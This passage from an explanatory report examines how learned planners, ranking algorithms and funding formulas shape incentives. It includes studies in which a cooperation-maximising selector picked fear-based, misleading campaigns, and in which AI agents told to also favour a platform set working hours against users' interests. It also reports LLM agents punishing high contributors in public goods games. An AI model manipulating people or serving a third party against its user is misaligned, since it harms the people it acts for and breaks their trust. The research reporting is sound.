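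This theorem shows what can happen, not that a proxy's mistakes are likely to fall on the worst outcomes. It also assumes that the program can find and reach whatever scores highest. Cross and colleagues therefore favour designs that optimise less hard, such as a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the highest-scoring share of its options. If one disastrous option among 1,000 has the top score, a program that picks at random from the top 5 percent chooses it only one time in fifty, but it will usually miss the best option too.

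### A governor that spreads fear

The cooperation rate measures neither the cost of incentives nor how a planner persuades people. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) simulated 80 agents in a network where a few agents have far more connections than the rest. Every ten steps, a language model proposed a campaign to encourage cooperation, and a selection program chose either that campaign or one of five alternatives. The researchers had deliberately added some campaigns that used fear or misleading claims.

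When the program simply chose the campaign with the highest expected cooperation, it picked a fear-based one all ten times and aimed it at the best-connected agents. The researchers compared this rule with two more restrictive ones.

| Selection rule | Cooperation | Autonomy (1 = full) |
|---|---|---|
| Most cooperation | 87.3% | 0.867 |
| Ban on forbidden campaigns, then the most intense one left | 80.2% | 0.960 |
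| Same ban, plus limits on pressure | 77.0% | 0.985 |

The ban alone removed most of the loss of autonomy. But the simulation calculates autonomy with a formula that lowers it as agents receive more influence and are more susceptible to it, while another formula raises the probability of cooperation with the same influence. The trade-off between cooperation and autonomy was therefore built in, and the experiment provides no evidence on whether fear makes real people cooperate.

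The model's own proposals consistently used moral appeals and factual claims, but the selection program chose a manipulative option instead because its rule counted only cooperation. The result therefore also isn't evidence that language models prefer to manipulate people. A language model trained to maximise cooperation might learn to write manipulative campaigns itself, but the model in this experiment was not trained that way.

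### A wrong model of the governed

A planner with the right objective can still misjudge how people will respond. Suppose ten people work equal hours, but one of them produces half of all output. If a tax rise makes her stop working and doesn't affect the others, total hours fall by 10 percent and output falls by 50 percent. A model that treats all workers as equally productive would predict the fall in hours correctly but would predict only a 10 percent fall in output.

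One remedy is to have the planner infer such differences from behaviour. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, built a planner that estimates each agent's hidden traits, such as skills, and uses them to predict the agent's next move. In one test, in which the planner assigned agents to teams on a small map, it correctly predicted that an agent would move to a nearby resource, while a planner that did not estimate hidden traits predicted that the agent would stay where it was.

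The planners then set taxes in a simulated economy with four workers of different skill. The rival planner raised equality, but productivity fell so sharply that overall welfare suffered. The planner that inferred traits achieved more equality than a planner with no predictive model, at about the same level of productivity. The rival planner had a poor model and failed in this test, but the planners differed in other ways too, so its worse predictions may not fully explain the failure.

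A program can practise on a model, trying thousands of policies without hurting anyone, but it also searches for policies that exploit the model's mistakes, as in the example of the 1,000 tax schedules. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the learning methods behind such planners depend on accurate simulators and can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong.

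### Taxing people whose AI agents choose for them

A planner may even predict behaviour perfectly and still misunderstand what it means. Tax theory usually assumes that people choose the amount of work that is best for them. If someone takes home $20 for her last hour of work, and $20 is just enough to make up for the effort, then working slightly less because of a tax neither helps nor harms her, apart from the tax she pays. The government can then judge a small tax change without asking whether she works too much.

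In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) study what happens when an AI agent chooses how many hours a person works and may also serve someone else, such as a platform that wants more work done. Suppose three people earn the same income, take home $20 for their last hour and would each work one hour less after a tax rise.

| Cost of the last hour to the worker | What the AI agent did | Effect of working an hour less |
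|---|---|---|
| $20 | Chose well | None |
| $30 | Made her work too much | $10 better off |
| $10 | Made her work too little | $10 worse off |

The government sees the same incomes and the same response in all three cases. Zhang, Xu and Chen prove that the same reform can help workers in one economy and harm them in another, even if both economies have identical income distributions and identical responses to taxes. A planner that learns only from such tax data cannot distinguish these economies, however much data it collects. It would need other information, such as surveys of how many hours people want to work or records of what the agents recommended and why.

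The researchers also tested how five AI models choose working hours. Each model chose from 27 options, ranging from 5 to 70 hours a week, each with a score that combined income, unmet needs and fatigue. When the researchers asked the models to act as a faithful assistant, the models chose the highest-scoring option in all 450 runs. In another 3,600 runs, the instructions also favoured a platform that wanted more completed work.

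| AI model (720 runs each) | Runs with too many hours | Runs with too few hours | Average error in weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9 | 0 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek | 21 | 15 | −0.07 |
| GLM | 20 | 65 | −0.70 |
| GPT-mini | 196 | 11 | +1.54 |
| Qwen | 132 | 92 | +0.15 |

GPT-mini and Qwen assigned most of their extra hours to the lowest-paid workers, while GLM mostly cut the hours of the highest-paid. Qwen's average error is small because its large errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out. No single correction to a tax schedule would suit the users of all five models.

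Even a model acting faithfully can make mistakes if it has to calculate the score itself. In a smaller test that gave the models only the formula for the score, Claude found the best option in all 18 of its attempts, but the other four models found it in only 8 of 72 combined.

The experiment shows that AI models can depart from a user's interests in different directions. The claim that this would lead a government to set the wrong taxes is still a prediction, because the models only recommended hours to imaginary workers. Restricting what the platform can tell the agent to do, or letting users overrule it, would also be more direct than correcting the agent's choices through taxes.

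### The wrong horizon

People need time to respond to a new incentive, so a planner that evaluates it too soon measures mostly its direct effect. Suppose a tax change has a direct effect of −10 on welfare and an incentive effect of +50 that builds up evenly over 120 days. After 8 days the total is about −7, so the planner drops a policy that would eventually have raised welfare by 40. If the signs were reversed, it would keep a policy that eventually lowers welfare.

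Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) found an error of this kind in *LLM Economist*. They had a language model act as the planner and set income taxes for simulated workers. Language models also played the workers, each with its own job, income and opinions. The planner could change the tax rates once per tax year, and they varied the number of steps in a year.

| Steps per tax year | Share of the best achievable welfare |
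|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

Workers took about 120 steps to adjust to new rates, so the planner stopped gaining from longer tax years once a year was long enough for them to finish. The comparison is weakened by unequal run lengths, since the run with the shortest years lasted only 310 steps, compared with 6,000 for the two longest. The planner changed taxes a similar number of times in the shortest run and the one with 128-step years, about 40 and 47, but workers in the shortest run had far less time overall. A planner with short years might have caught up in a longer run.

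The planner also did worse if it never settled on a set of rates. Without the instruction to return to the best rates found so far, welfare fell from 84.9 to 63.0 percent of the optimum.

The planner in the matrix games looks only one learning step ahead, which was enough because those players adjust immediately and cooperation raises payoffs in the same round. It would fail where a policy has to do harm before it does good. In Buchanan's game from the section on help, a single refusal lowers the helper's payoff by 2 now and raises it by 1 in every later round, so a planner that counts only the next round never refuses. This failure is a prediction, since nobody has tested the learning rule on that game.

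### Options and people the planner leaves out

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known automated tax planner. In its simulated economy, workers gathered materials, traded them and built houses for income, while the planner learned to set a tax rate for each income bracket. The planner's taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16 percent over a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

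The planner set the tax rates, but the workers learned to pay less by shifting their income between tax periods. For example, suppose the rate is 40 percent on the first 100 coins earned in a period and 10 percent on anything above that. Someone who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 80 in tax. Someone who earns all 200 in one period and nothing in the other pays 50.

The planner's schedule still performed well despite the tax avoidance, probably because the workers learned to avoid tax during the simulation, when the planner could still adjust its rates in response. It can't adjust if workers discover a trick after it has stopped learning. A 2021 version of *The AI Economist* reported that the planner's advantage over the Saez formula depended on the size of the economy. In one layout, the total of workers' weighted utilities rose by over 8 percent with four workers but only 2 percent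 with ten.

An objective can also leave some people out. Karten and colleagues let simulated workers elect the planner each year. In a society of three, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25 percent less utility than the other two. Elections worked better with a hundred workers. The planner changed almost every year, and some of the new tax schedules were very good, though welfare declined under the bad ones.

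People outside the simulation are even easier to miss. Suppose the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are companies, and cooperating means keeping prices high. The learned planner would raise their combined profit from 2 to 6 a round. If high prices cost customers 7, social welfare falls by 3, but V doesn't include the customers' loss. No experiment with the learning rule has included such outsiders, but the danger is realistic. A 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, which Rawat cites, found that pricing programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level even without a planner. To avoid making this worse, the planner's designers would have to include the customers' losses in V before training.

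## People who learn to steer the algorithm that sets their incentives

A program that learns from behaviour sets people's future terms based on what they do now, so people who understand this have a reason to act differently. Refusing a good price or turning down work looks foolish on its own, but it can lead to better terms later. A factory that wastes power to inflate its baseline is making the same calculation. If the program keeps updating, the opportunity recurs after every update.

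### Targets that rise with performance

In the *ratchet effect*, people hold back because a planner raises their target whenever they do well. Economists studied it in Soviet factories, where managers avoided beating their targets by much.

Suppose a warehouse program gives each worker a daily target, adding 50 cents to their pay for every item they pack above it and deducting 50 cents for every item below it. Packing one more item takes effort worth 20 cents, so with a fixed target the worker gains 30 cents. Now suppose the program sets each month's target at the worker's own average from the month before. Packing one more item a day then earns the worker 50 cents a day this month but loses them 50 cents a day next month. With a monthly discount factor δ, the net gain is 0.3 − 0.5δ dollars a day, which is negative when δ is above 0.6. For a completely patient worker (δ = 1), the later loss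 cancels the bonus, leaving only the effort of packing the extra item.

Working fast would be worthwhile again for a worker who is leaving at the end of the month, because they have no later target to worry about. It would also be worthwhile if the program based the target on the average of 50 workers, because an extra item would then raise each worker's target by only a fiftieth of an item, which costs 1 cent. The 50 workers could still gain by agreeing to slow down together, but each would be tempted to break the agreement, a social dilemma that benefits the employer.

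Less frequent updates can help too. If the program revises targets once a year, using the whole year's average, the worker does not incur the loss for twelve months. Someone with a monthly discount factor of 0.95 values money a year away at 0.95¹², or 54 percent, of its present value. They slow down under monthly revisions but work fast under yearly ones. But a yearly target may be badly out of date.

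### A buyer who refuses good prices

A program that learns what to charge a customer from that customer's purchases creates a similar incentive. When someone opens a web page, an automatic auction often sells the advertising space on it. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, point out that many of these auctions have only one bidder, so the seller's income depends on the minimum price. The same advertiser may return thousands of times a day, which gives the seller's program plenty of data to learn what the advertiser will pay.

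Suppose an advertisement is worth 0.80 to a buyer each time. A truthful buyer accepts any price up to 0.80, and a standard learning program ends up charging about that much. But if the buyer accepts only prices below 0.10, the program learns that higher prices bring in nothing and soon charges less than 0.10.

The usual test of such a program measures *regret*, the difference between what the seller earned and what the best fixed price would have earned against the same responses. The buyer rejected every price above 0.10, so no fixed price would have earned much more. Regret is therefore low, and the test doesn't reveal the problem. Amin and colleagues instead compare the seller's income with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer, a measure they call *strategic regret*.

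They then prove that the outcome depends on the buyer's *horizon*, the sum of the buyer's discount factors over all rounds. Over a long series of rounds, a buyer with a discount factor of 0.9 has a horizon of about 10, and one with a discount factor of 0.99 has a horizon of about 100. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) states the theorem precisely: when values lie between 0 and 1, every learning program loses at least a twelfth of the horizon to some kind of buyer. With a horizon of 100, this minimum is about 8 in total, which is trivial over a million rounds. If the buyer doesn't discount the future at all, the horizon is a million and the minimum is more than 83,000, so the seller keeps losing money however long it learns.

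Amin and colleagues also describe a simple program that limits the damage. It starts at a price of 1, lowers the price by a small percentage after each rejection and stops lowering it once the buyer accepts. By rejecting once more, the buyer gives up a good purchase now but makes all later purchases slightly cheaper. The table shows the price, calculated from these rules, at which a buyer with a value of 0.80 accepts.

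| Buyer's horizon | Final price with cuts of 1% | Final price with cuts of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 rounds | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 100 rounds | 0.40 | 0.73 |

Smaller price cuts make lying less profitable, but the program takes longer to reach an acceptable price. Even a truthful buyer rejects 23 prices when each cut is 1 percent and 224 when each cut is 0.1 percent.

In another program by Amin and colleagues, the seller tries out each price for a while and then charges the most profitable one for the rest of a phase. Purchases in the second part of the phase don't affect later prices, so the buyer has no reason to lie there. Lying in the first part means giving up good purchases, and more of them the longer that part lasts. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) improves on these results with a program that deters lying and comes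 close to the theoretical minimum loss.

All of these programs rely on the buyer being less patient than the seller. Amin and colleagues think this is realistic for advertising, since an advertisement for a film is almost worthless long after the film's release. It is less realistic for an employer's dealings with permanent staff. If every buyer appears only once, the problem disappears, because no buyer benefits from the lower prices that their own refusals cause.

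Learning can even earn the seller less than ignoring the data. A seller who always charged 0.50 would earn more from the buyer with a horizon of 100 than one who learned using price cuts of 1 percent and ended at 0.40. The buyer's refusals also waste advertising space that the buyer valued, so the seller loses more than the buyer gains.

### Stable rules and optimal rules

A learned rule can go wrong even if nobody tries to steer it. *Performative prediction* is the study of predictions that influence what they predict, such as Merton's self-defeating prophecy. It applies to any rule that a program fits to data on people who respond to the rule.

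Let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss from using rule θ on data D, and let D(θ) be the data that people generate when θ is in force. *Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes two goals:

- A rule θ is *stable* if no other rule has a lower loss on D(θ), so retraining on the data it produces leaves it unchanged.
- A rule θ is *optimal* if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), which takes into account that a different rule would produce different data.

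For example, suppose a small bus company loses $1 for every fare dodger it fails to catch. If it checks a share x of passengers, 90 − 80x people a day dodge the fare, and the checks cost 50x² dollars. Its program treats last month's number of dodgers, a, as fixed and minimises a(1 − x) + 50x², which gives x = a/100.

| Share of passengers checked | Fare dodgers | Lost fares | Cost of checks | Total loss |
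|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (stable) | 50 | $25.00 | $12.50 | $37.50 |
| 65% (close to optimal) | 38 | $13.30 | $21.13 | $34.43 |

Checking half of the passengers is stable, because it produces 50 dodgers and the program then recommends checking half again. Checking 65 percent is better, but it doesn't last. The extra checks reduce the number of dodgers to 38, which makes those checks look wasteful in the data, so the program recommends checking only 38 percent.

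Retraining doesn't always settle, either. If the company starts with no checks, the program recommends checking 90 percent of passengers, then 18, then 76, and eventually approaches 50. But if passengers respond more strongly, with 120 − 140x dodgers a day (and never fewer than zero), it alternates between checking everyone and checking nobody. *Performative Prediction* proves that retraining reaches a stable rule if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data change little when the rule changes. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may not settle.

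Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, note that a stable rule can be far from optimal, and give methods for finding the optimal one under certain conditions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) compares the optimal rule to the leader's choice in a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to an action and the others then respond. The bus company can act as a leader only if it keeps checking 65 percent of passengers even when checking fewer looks better based on its own data. To know that 65 percent is better, it also has to predict how passengers would respond. The learned planner for the matrix games makes this kind of prediction one learning step ahead.

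### Drivers who create a shortage

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber add a *surge* charge to fares when riders outnumber available drivers. The charge is meant to attract drivers and persuade some riders to wait, but drivers can trigger it by making themselves unavailable. In May 2019 a television station reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were switching off their apps together until fares rose. They did this five minutes before a plane landed. "All the airplanes, we know when they land," one driver explained (Youn, 2019, *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*).

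Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, explain the incentive with a game between two drivers. An average of D riders want a trip, where D is between 1 and 2, and each driver can serve one rider. If S drivers are online and S is below D, the fare is

base fare + maximum surge × (D − S)/D

Otherwise, riders pay only the base fare. A driver who has gone offline can switch the app back on and accept a rider before the fare drops again. But if only one driver goes offline, the other takes the first rider, and the offline driver gets a rider with probability only D − 1.

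Suppose the base fare and the maximum surge are both $10, and riders accept any fare. With D = 1.8, the average earnings are:

| Demand of 1.8 | Stay on | Go off |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on | 9, 9 | 14.4, 11.6 |
| Go off | 11.6, 14.4 | 18, 18 |

Going off is the dominant strategy, so both drivers do it and the fare doubles. With D = 1.2, the risk of missing out is greater:

| Demand of 1.2 | Stay on | Go off |
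|---|---|---|
| Stay on | 6, 6 | 11.7, 2.3 |
| Go off | 2.3, 11.7 | 12, 12 |

This is a Stag Hunt with two equilibria, one in which both drivers stay online and one in which both go offline. A driver does better by going offline only if the other is at least 92 percent likely to do the same. That may be why the drivers at the airport went offline at the same moment.

Going offline is cooperation among the drivers, but it harms the riders. Suppose there are 100 drivers and 100 riders, and the riders' maximum fares are spread evenly between $10 and $30. In the version of the model with many drivers, the best fare for the drivers as a group is $15, which is too high for a quarter of the riders. The drivers earn $1,125 instead of the $1,000 they would earn at $10, while the riders' benefit, net of fares, falls from $1,000 to about $560. The drivers also save the cost of 25 trips, but social welfare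 still falls if those trips were worth driving for $10.

The surge was meant to reduce shortages, so it backfires when drivers respond by creating one. In the two-driver game, this works partly because the fare takes time to drop, so drivers can return and still collect the higher fare. A slower update therefore makes steering easier here, whereas in the warehouse it made steering harder because workers had to wait longer for their reward. But faster updates would not necessarily stop the drivers. Schröder and colleagues also simulated 160 drivers at an airport where fares adjusted instantly. A driver who came back online then lowered the fare, so going offline helped only the others, but the drivers still gained as a group. With 57 percent of them offline, average earnings rose from $12 to $14.39 an hour. When drivers would stay offline for at most 20 minutes, the simulation produced repeated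 short surges.

### What the fares show

To look for such surges in practice, Schröder and colleagues recorded about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents between May 31 and June 25, 2019. At Reagan National, the estimates showed a sustained surge during rush hour, when traffic kept drivers busy, followed by short surges between about 7 p.m. and 3 a.m. The short surges added about $10 and lasted about 20 minutes.

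Changes in demand don't explain the evening pattern well. Older taxi records showed fairly steady demand through the day, and the number of seats on arriving planes was only weakly related to the surges. Similar patterns appeared at several other locations, including some in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai.

The data can't prove that drivers caused the surges in those places, because the researchers could see fares but not which drivers were online. Their statistics also didn't clearly separate locations with suspicious surges from those without. At railway stations, a full train could cause a sudden rise in demand without drivers' involvement. The evidence of manipulation is strongest at Reagan National, where the drivers had described it themselves. Uber said the practice was not widespread and that the company had safeguards, but Digital Trends' *Uber drivers reportedly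 triggering higher fares through Surge Club* reports that drivers elsewhere in the country disagreed.

After the reports from Reagan National, Uber limited the maximum surge there. Schröder and colleagues argue that such a cap may not help and could make things worse. If high fares deter riders, a smaller surge can make going offline less risky. Drivers can also compensate for a cap by going offline in larger numbers. The table applies their formula to the example with 100 riders, treating the cap as a reduction of the whole surge schedule.

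| Maximum surge | Share of drivers who go offline | Fare | Share of riders who still travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 25% | $15 | 75% |
| $10 | 50% | $15 | 75% |
| $5 | 100% | $15 | 75% |
| $2.50 | 100% | $12.50 | 87.5% |

Cutting the cap from $20 to $5 changes nothing for riders, but cutting it to $2.50 helps them. Larger groups of drivers also find it harder to coordinate going offline, since each driver earns more by staying online while the others are off. In the two-driver game with fixed demand, a $9 cap is low enough to keep both drivers online when demand is 1.2, but the cap has to be below about $2.20 when demand is 1.8. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt moderate caps, but it doesn't apply to very low ones. The evening surges at Reagan National continued under Uber's cap, though the data don't show how common they were before it.

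Lyft, Uber's main American competitor, threatened to remove drivers who manipulated fares. Schröder and colleagues instead recommend shared rides, which reduce the number of drivers needed, and better public transport, which gives riders an alternative when fares rise. They warn that electricity prices that adjust automatically to supply and demand could create similar incentives, especially because people can't easily change when they use much of their power.

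### Publishers who learn what a feed rewards

In January 2018 Facebook changed the algorithm that ranks posts in the News Feed. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen relationships and improve well-being by showing people more from friends and family and less video to watch passively. He expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to describe another motive. Comments, likes and shares had been falling, and some staff feared that users might eventually leave.

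The new ranking was designed to maximise a score for "meaningful social interactions". A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a share without added text 5, and a significant comment or a share with text 30. These points were then multiplied according to how closely the people were connected. The extra weight on reactions was meant to reflect a post's greater emotional impact, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

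Friendly and hostile comments counted equally toward the score. A post that 100 people like earns 100 points, while one that provokes 20 people to comment angrily can earn 600. A post by the online publisher BuzzFeed about things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" drew 16,000 comments, many of them hostile to BuzzFeed or to other commenters. If Facebook counted every comment as significant, the comments were worth as much as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

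Facebook's researchers found that political parties were adapting too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 percent negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints. Many parties, including some that had become more negative, worried about the long-term effects on democracy. If their account is right, the ranking created a new social dilemma for them, in which each party gained attention by attacking even if all of them would have preferred a calmer debate.

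Some results were good. People spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The number of comments fell more slowly, and users found posts from close contacts more trustworthy and meaningful. But in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had become worse. Hagey and Horwitz report that the effects of emphasizing comments and shares outweighed the benefits.

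Facebook's staff proposed several remedies, including removing the boost for posts that the program predicted people would pass along in long chains of shares. In early tests, this reduced false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook made the change for posts on health and civic matters. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but did not want to launch it if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions, the proxy that the change was meant to correct.

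Facebook replied that the ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. A spokesman defended the original aim, telling Fox Business that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people's well-being than the alternative. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people exploit every optimisation in some way and that Facebook had a team to limit this. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely political posts were to draw comments and shares.

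The documents are good evidence that publishers and parties believed the ranking rewarded anger and acted on that belief, but weaker evidence of how much angrier content on Facebook became. Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13 percent in the first half of 2018. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 percent over 15 months, but that period began with clashes over Catalan independence. About 14 months after the change, another report, based on data from the tracking company NewsWhip, found that divisive topics had risen and angry reactions dominated many pages. Nieman Lab cautioned that this content might have risen even without the new ranking.

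Later experiments have mostly measured how a feed affects the people who read it. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, summarises two of them. Changing Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election altered what people saw but had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months. On X (formerly Twitter), a ranked feed increased engagement and shifted some political opinions compared with a chronological one.

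Clementson argues that such studies miss a second effect, because ranking also teaches people what to post, which gradually changes what everyone can read. An experiment that changes only some readers' feeds can't measure this well, because publishers still write for the ranking most people have, and readers in both groups choose from the same supply of posts. To measure the incentive effect, researchers would have to change the ranking for whole communities, or for only some publishers, and then compare what people post.

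### Paying for public goods by the square root

The bus company's program and Facebook's ranking rely on past data. A funding formula can be open to steering even without learning anything, if it calculates each payment from what people do. *Quadratic funding* is a formula of this kind for solving the public goods problem. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, propose that people donate to whichever projects they like and a sponsor adds a subsidy. If person i gives cᵢ, the project receives

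F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

A project gets $100 if one person gives $100, but $10,000 if 100 people give $1 each, and the sponsor pays $9,900 of that.

The formula rewards wide support because projects with many beneficiaries suffer most from free riding. If four people give equal amounts, a small extra donation from one of them raises the project's funding by four times as much. A selfish donor therefore keeps giving until another dollar of funding is worth only 25 cents to them. At that point it is worth $1 to the four of them together, which is what it costs. Buterin and colleagues prove that this works in general. Each donor stops when their own benefit from another dollar of funding equals the square root of their donation divided by the sum of the square roots of all donations, and these fractions add up to 1.

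The proof assumes that every donor is a separate person who acts alone. Someone who gives $100 through 20 fake accounts, at $5 each, gets the project $2,000. Buterin and colleagues point out that this fraud is profitable even if the sponsor can pay only a tenth of that amount. The project then receives $200, so a donor who owns it doubles their money. They regard reliable identity checks as essential.

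Real people can also collude. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) describes how two projects can profit by funding each other. Suppose two project owners have $100 each. If both owners give $50 to each project, each project receives (√50 + √50)², or $200.

| First owner's project, second owner's project | Share with the other | Keep it all |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the other | $200, $200 | $50, $291 |
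| Keep it all | $291, $50 | $100, $100 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the collusion would fail if the owners met only once. Larger groups face the same difficulty. In an example by Buterin and colleagues, 100 people give $1,000 each and split a payout of $1 million. A member who secretly gives nothing saves $1,000 and loses only $199 of the payout. But project owners who meet in every funding round can punish a partner who cheats. As with the drivers, repeated dealings help the insiders cooperate at everyone else's expense. A limited subsidy pool makes collusion less profitable because there is less money to capture.

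Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, has used quadratic funding on a large scale and attracted many fake accounts. Bernardineli (2021), in *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 11*, estimated that 6.4 percent of users in round 11 were fake. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* reports that the platform flagged 16,073 of 44,886 contributors in round 14, or 36 percent. The process flagged about 1.6 times as many accounts as human reviewers would have, so the true share was probably nearer 22 percent. Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report* says the platform flagged 23 percent of contributors in round 15, who had given 17.5 percent of the money.

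People may have created many of these accounts for reasons other than the subsidy. Gitcoin attributed a large portion of the fake accounts in round 14 to "airdrop farming", in which people open many accounts hoping a project will later give free digital tokens to its users. The figures therefore show how easily people could create fake donors, but not how much of the subsidy they were trying to steal.

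Honest donors can also distort how quadratic funding allocates money. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, prove that it spends too much on a project if the donors care about each other. Suppose each of the four donors counts the benefit to all four as their own. They keep giving until another dollar of funding is worth only 25 cents to the whole group. Concern for others normally helps fund public goods, but the subsidy already corrects for selfishness, which these donors don't have. When the subsidy pool is fixed, a large, close-knit group also takes money from projects whose supporters are less connected.

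Six of the eight volunteer managers Miller and colleagues interviewed at Gitcoin complained that the formula favoured the most popular projects, and several called it a "popularity contest". Donors had no time to read every proposal and gave to projects they knew, so project owners had reason to put their effort into becoming known.

Miller and colleagues designed a replacement that takes connections between donors into account. In their simulations, it produced more social welfare than the original when donors cared about each other, and the managers they interviewed strongly preferred it for distributing money. Gitcoin has since used it in 89 percent of its funding rounds, distributing over $4 million. The researchers didn't simulate how donors would adapt to the new formula over several rounds. If connected donors attract less subsidy, supporters of the same project have a reason to hide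 their connections, for instance by making small donations to unrelated projects.

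## AI agents under sanctions and other cooperation mechanisms

People developed fines, rewards and reputations to govern other people. A planner can't assume that the same mechanisms will work on AI agents that run on language models.

To test how AI agents respond to sanctions and other cooperation mechanisms, researchers replace the people in a standard social dilemma experiment with copies of a language model. Each agent receives a written description of the rules and the results so far, then replies with a decision, such as how many tokens to contribute. A program calculates the payoffs, adds them to the next prompt and repeats the process for ten or more rounds. To study punishment, researchers let agents pay to reduce each other's earnings after each round, or let each agent choose between a group that has this option and one that doesn't.

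### Punishment that falls on contributors

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) copies the public goods game that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran around the world. Four agents each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each of them. In the version with punishment, an agent can pay 1 token to remove 3 from another. The paper uses six sizes of the freely available Qwen 2.5 model, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

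| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution without punishment | Change with punishment | Extra punishment per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

In human groups, the option to punish raised final contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Among the agents, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The agents had less room to improve, since they gave 8 to 16 tokens even without punishment, but this doesn't explain why their contributions fell.

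At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more also received more punishment. Human free riders sometimes punish cooperators out of revenge, but the agents' punishments barely correlated with the punishment they had received in the previous round. The models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters targeted high contributors in the first round, before any agent had been punished.

An agent always loses 0.6 tokens by contributing one more, because only 0.4 comes back. If the table's last column counts punishment points, each of which removes 3 tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost about another 1.9 tokens for each extra token it gave. The largest model punished low contributors instead, so giving an extra token saved it about 0.75 tokens in punishment, slightly more than the 0.6 it lost by contributing. Its contributions still fell by half a token, so better-aimed punishment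 wasn't enough to raise them. Teo found that the agents hardly adjusted to what happened during the game, and the threat of punishment has little effect on players who don't learn from it. Without punishment, human contributions fall by about 0.9 tokens a round, while the agents' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose.

These figures come from prompts that called the sanction "deduction points". Teo also tested the same sanction under the names "fee", "points" and "punishment". In the 14-billion-parameter model, the sanction lowered contributions by 1.8 tokens when it was called "punishment" and by 6.6 when it was called "points". The 7-billion-parameter model contributed slightly more with "fees" than with no sanction. The targeting pattern also changed with the wording, and Teo regards it as a secondary result that needs replication. The finding that punishment produced nothing close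 to the gain seen in humans is more secure than any particular number in the table.

### Reasoning models and a choice of group

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a game of 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first joined a group with or without sanctions and then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them among its members. Agents in the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 more tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. The prompts explained the rules but did not tell the agents what to aim for.

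Without sanctions, an agent earned 40 tokens a round if nobody contributed and 52 if everyone contributed everything. Each token contributed added 0.6 tokens to total earnings, so the amount agents lost through sanctions can be calculated. In the table, a free rider is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer in a round.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free riders | Earnings per round | Lost through sanctions |
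|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 | 3.4 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 | 5.2 |
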